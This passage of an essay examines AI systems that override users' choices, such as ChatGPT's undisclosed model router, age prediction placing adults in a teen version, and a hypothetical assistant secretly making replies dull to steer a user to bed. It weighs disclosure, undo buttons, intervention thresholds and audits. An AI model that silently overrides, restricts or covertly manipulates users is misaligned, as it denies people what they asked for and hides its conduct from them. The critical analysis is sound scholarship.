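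| What the user needs to know | What users had in September 2025 | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An override has happened | The model's name, if they asked | Decide whether they mind |
| Which wish the system set aside | Nothing, unless they compared that name with their own choice | Ask for the right thing back |
| What evidence it used | A general phrase about sensitive and emotional topics | Correct a misreading |
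| Whose rule it applied | Turley's explanation, after the complaints | Complain to the right company |
| How to undo it | No way of undoing it | Get what they first asked for |

For one message, the notice could be short:

> You had chosen GPT-4o, but a more cautious model answered this message because our system flagged "I can't do this any more" as a possible sign of distress. This is OpenAI's rule for all accounts. You can also get an answer from GPT-4o, or tell us that we misread you.

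If the user was complaining about a spreadsheet, they can see the mistake at once from the quoted phrase. The sentence about the rule matters most in an app that another business built on OpenAI's model, because the rule may belong to that business and OpenAI may be unable to change it.

Some users would be worse off seeing the full notice. A woman who has written about a violent husband may not want a banner about distress where he can read it. Someone who really is in despair might take the notice as an accusation. The app could show a small label beside the reply, with the rest one tap away. This would also help with repetition, since someone who saw the full notice twenty times in an evening would stop reading it. The app could also keep GPT-4o's answer and show it below the careful one.

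When a developer explains the evidence behind an override, users also learn how to avoid the rule. The developer has good reason to worry about that if the rule protects other people, for instance by stopping a user from getting help to poison someone. If the rule protects only the user, someone who rewords a message to reach their chosen model has more or less told the developer what they want.

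### Publicity and disclosed nudges

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required the people who choose principles for a society to assume that everyone will know what those principles are. This *publicity condition* rules out principles that would work only if people didn't know about them. Thaler and Sunstein adapted the idea in *Nudge* (2008), arguing that a government should not choose a policy it could not or would not defend in public.

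Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his condition applies to a chatbot only by analogy. Thaler and Sunstein's version is easier to apply, but also easier to satisfy, because a developer can pass if it could defend its policy in public, even if it never tells anyone about the policy. Turley did defend the router in public, after users had found it.

*The Ethics of Nudge* (Luc Bovens, 2009) draws a more useful distinction between announcing that an institution uses a certain kind of influence and making each instance of that influence visible. OpenAI's announcement of 2 September did only the former. Making each instance visible would have required something like the label beside the reply. Bovens also observed that nudges tend to work best when people are unaware of them, which gives developers an argument for not disclosing them.

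That argument holds only for some interventions. An assistant that makes its replies dull so that Daniel will go to bed has to hide what it is doing, because he would be annoyed and keep chatting if he knew. A careful reply to a suicidal message doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, and a crisis line number is just as useful when it is labeled as an intervention.

Researchers have tested whether gentler kinds of influence still work when disclosed. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form came with a choice already selected. The researchers told some participants about this beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The preselected choice still influenced both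 groups.

Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016) moved healthy snacks next to the till in railway station shops, and in one shop put up a sign explaining why. Customers bought more of the healthy snacks with or without the sign, though they didn't buy fewer unhealthy ones. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) similarly found that suggesting an amount to donate to climate protection still raised contributions after participants learned the purpose of the suggestion.

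These results make it harder to claim that influence has to be secret, but they don't fully apply to the router. The participants kept all their options, and customers who read a sign about snacks don't infer that a company thinks they are unwell. Defaults also work best on people without a firm view, and someone who had selected GPT-4o from the menu had one. Disclosure would probably cause more resistance among the router's users. OpenAI could test this by randomly labeling some low-risk diverted messages and recording how many users switched back, reworded the message or left.

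Telling people about a default may not help them resist it. Mary Steffel and colleagues (2016) found that disclosing the purpose of a default did little to weaken its influence, while prompting people to spell out their own preferences did more. So telling users about an override without letting them reverse it could leave them informed but with no more control than before.

### What an undo button can restore

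An override of a single reply is the easiest to reverse, because the user can get a second answer within seconds. A changed setting is nearly as easy, as long as the old value is still available and the system doesn't change the setting again.

A stored inference is harder to reverse. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult in rare situations involving a serious safety risk. The company keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. These limits reduce the damage from a mistaken note, but they don't correct it. Suppose a crime writer's questions about overdoses produced a note about self-harm. The writer would need to see the note to dispute it, and deleting it wouldn't change any replies it had already made more guarded. If the system had passed the inference to another component, someone would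 have to delete it there too.

Users can't restore a retired model or an account that the company has closed, but the company often can. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day in August, and it still supplied the model to software developers after February. Whether such a decision can be reversed therefore depends partly on what the company keeps and for how long.

The company cannot reverse some effects either. If an assistant silently holds an email until morning and a job offer expires at midnight, releasing the email does not bring back the offer. After a year with a blander assistant, a user may no longer want the old one, even if they can press "undo" to get it back. In both cases, the company has to notify the user before the damage is done.

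### How sure a developer should be

A developer also has to decide how likely distortion must be before it intervenes. Let *p* be the probability that the user's preference is distorted, *H* the harm that an intervention averts if it is, and *C* the cost of a wrongful override if it isn't. The expected benefit of intervening is:

*pH* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). If *H* is 100, the threshold rises with *C* as follows:

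| Cost of a wrongful override (*C*) | Intervene if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |

About 6.4 per cent of the hypothetical classifier's flags for severe reality distortion were right. That would be enough to justify intervening if *C* were 5 but not if it were 50. A better classifier could change that, and so could a different opinion about how bad it is to override someone wrongly.

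The formula favours the developer because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the intervention works whenever the preference is distorted. If it works only half the time, the expected harm averted falls to 50 and the threshold for a *C* of 5 rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, so the 6.4 per cent flags no longer meet it. The second is that an override does no harm when the system is right about the user. Someone who thinks that Daniel loses something whenever the assistant ignores his answer would count *C* for every override, which makes the threshold *C*/*H*, or 50 per cent when *C* is 50.

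A notice and an undo button lower *C*, because a wrongly overridden user can quickly get back what they asked for. They may also lower *H*, since some people who need the intervention will undo it. Suppose the button cuts *C* from 50 to 5, but half of the people who would have benefited undo the intervention, so *H* falls from 100 to 50. The threshold still drops from 33 to 9.1 per cent. A developer who wants to act on weak evidence therefore has a self-interested reason to make its interventions easy to reverse.

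The developer now sets both numbers, usually without writing them down. If it substitutes its own costs for the user's, its fear of lawsuits will lead it to intervene too often. It can also justify almost any intervention by imagining a large enough harm. With *H* at 10,000 and *C* at 5, a probability of 0.05 per cent would be enough to justify intervening. *H* should be the harm that this particular intervention averts on average among people with distorted preferences. When the intervention is a change of model, that harm is much less than the value of a life.

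Users know most about *C*. A poet who writes about grief every day will suffer more from a router that reacts to sadness than someone who uses ChatGPT for tax questions will, and each could choose in advance how readily it steps in. Clinicians know more about *H*. A public panel or a regulator could set the default for people who don't choose. If a developer published its threshold, outsiders could also work out how it weighs *C* against *H*. A threshold of 1 per cent implies that the developer treats a wrongful override as about one ninety-ninth as bad as the harm it hopes to avert, and its users could say whether they agree.

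### Age prediction as a test of appeal

A wrong guess by ChatGPT's age-prediction system is relatively easy to appeal, because users can prove their date of birth. A user whom the router wrongly judged to be distressed has no document that shows how they felt at the time.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places people in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system uses signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can place someone in the teen version even if they signed up with an adult's date of birth.

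If Daniel wrote his novel with ChatGPT, his late hours might get him mistaken for a teenager. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that late-night use can lead to this mistake, and reports that the system errs on the side of caution when a user's age is unclear. Daniel might then get the teen version, which could refuse to help with a gory chapter in order to protect minors, even though he is an adult.

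If an updated prediction moved Daniel's account, OpenAI would at least email him and prompt him to verify his age, and he could check his age category in the settings. That is far better than the router, which gives no notice. But the help page lists the kinds of evidence only in general terms, so he still wouldn't know whether his bedtime or his plot had caused the move.

To reverse this, he would verify his age through Persona, an outside company that OpenAI uses. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only his date of birth or an estimate of his age. Once he has verified his age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on his account.

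Some users resent having to prove their age. TechRadar quotes one who wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies". The burden of proof falls on the adult, whereas the Mental Capacity Act puts it on whoever doubts the adult's capacity. OpenAI can reply that shops also ask young-looking customers for proof of age, and that a child in the adult version may come to real harm. But a shop assistant looks at a card and hands it back, and Daniel may reasonably prefer not to send a selfie to a company he has never heard of, even though he stays in the teen version if he declines.

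Some adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version may be unable to reverse the decision. In January, OpenAI promised that people in this position would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Its later help page repeats the promise for adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version, but says that verification isn't available for every account and that a fault in the mobile app has shown the option to people who can't use it. An adult whom the system placed in the teen version from the start may therefore have to check whether they can appeal at all.

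Parents have less power than their children to appeal a decision about the child's age. OpenAI notifies a linked parent before it removes teen protections from an account, but a parent who thinks this is a mistake can't verify the child's age. Only the account holder can, and a sixteen-year-old who has just gained access to the adult version has little reason to do so.

An override works more like advice when users can easily reverse it, as one feature of ChatGPT's teen version shows. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, ChatGPT can redirect them to a mode that offers hints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that researchers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute could sometimes press "Show me the answer" and get the finished work. The researchers counted this as a failure, and it may be one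 for a thirteen-year-old. But the same button lets a forty-year-old evening student whom the system has mistaken for a teenager decline the hints and get the answer.

OpenAI concedes that age prediction isn't perfect, but its help page gives no error rates. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, RAND researcher Ryan McBain points out that the launch materials omitted the share of actual teenagers the system identifies. The 12 per cent rate for minors classed as adults came from press reports. The Decoder put under-age users at about 100 million a week, so at that rate the system would have missed about 12 million of them.

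OpenAI also did not publish the share of adults it wrongly treats as minors, the error that concerns Daniel. If that share were 1 per cent in a population of 400 million adults, four million people would have to choose between proving their age and accepting a teenager's limits. Making the system more cautious reduces the number of minors it misses but increases the number of adults it wrongly restricts, so judging the system requires both error rates.

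Evidence suggests that both errors occur. Adults have complained of being stuck in the teen version. Business Today reports that in the Common Sense Media tests, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an earlier study of several chatbots, found that the chatbots could estimate a user's age but took no action when they identified a child. Neither test shows how common these failures are among real users.

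Stricter proof of age would not remove the trade-off. McBain describes a boy who drew wrinkles and stubble on his face with a marker and persuaded the age check on Roblox, a gaming platform, that he was over 21. A company can stop him by requiring a passport, but that shuts out adults who don't have one or won't send it.

### Records that outsiders could audit

Users discovered the 2025 router partly because the technical data behind ChatGPT's replies included the name of the model that wrote them. If OpenAI had removed that field, Lex would have had only a change of tone as evidence. Outside scrutiny shouldn't depend on whether a developer happens to leave such data visible.

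A developer could keep a short record of each override, listing the date, the version of the rule, the wish it set aside, the type of evidence and the system's estimated probability. The record should also show whether the user saw a notice, whether they reversed the decision, and how long any appeal took. It need not contain the conversation, but a list of the evenings when someone seemed distressed is still sensitive, so the developer would have to delete individual records after a fixed period and publish only totals.

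Auditors would also need to repeat the developer's tests. McBain notes that OpenAI has published scores for how its models handle sensitive subjects with under-18s, but not the prompts, the number of cases or the detailed grading instructions. He wants outside researchers to be able to check whether the system identifies teenagers, whether its replies have become safer, and whether young people behave differently as a result. The number of accounts in a protected mode doesn't measure any of these things. Instagram reported 54 million active teen accounts, but researchers who tested 47 of its safety features judged only eight fully functional. Meta disputed their report.

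Legislators have begun to require audits, in Adam's Law for children's companion chatbots and in broader European rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires such services to assess the risks they create, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to some data. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions over the following months. These could include whether an audit of a search engine covers a router for emotional messages.

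Auditors can't tell from the success rate of appeals how many people a system has misclassified. Suppose a system wrongly places 10,000 adults in a teen version, 1,000 of them appeal and 950 succeed. The developer can truthfully report that 95 per cent of appeals by adults succeeded, while 9,050 adults remain in the teen version. Some never saw the email telling them about the change, and others didn't want to send a selfie to prove their age. To estimate how many adults like these there are, an auditor would have to contact a random sample of people in the teen version who never appealed and ask how old they are.
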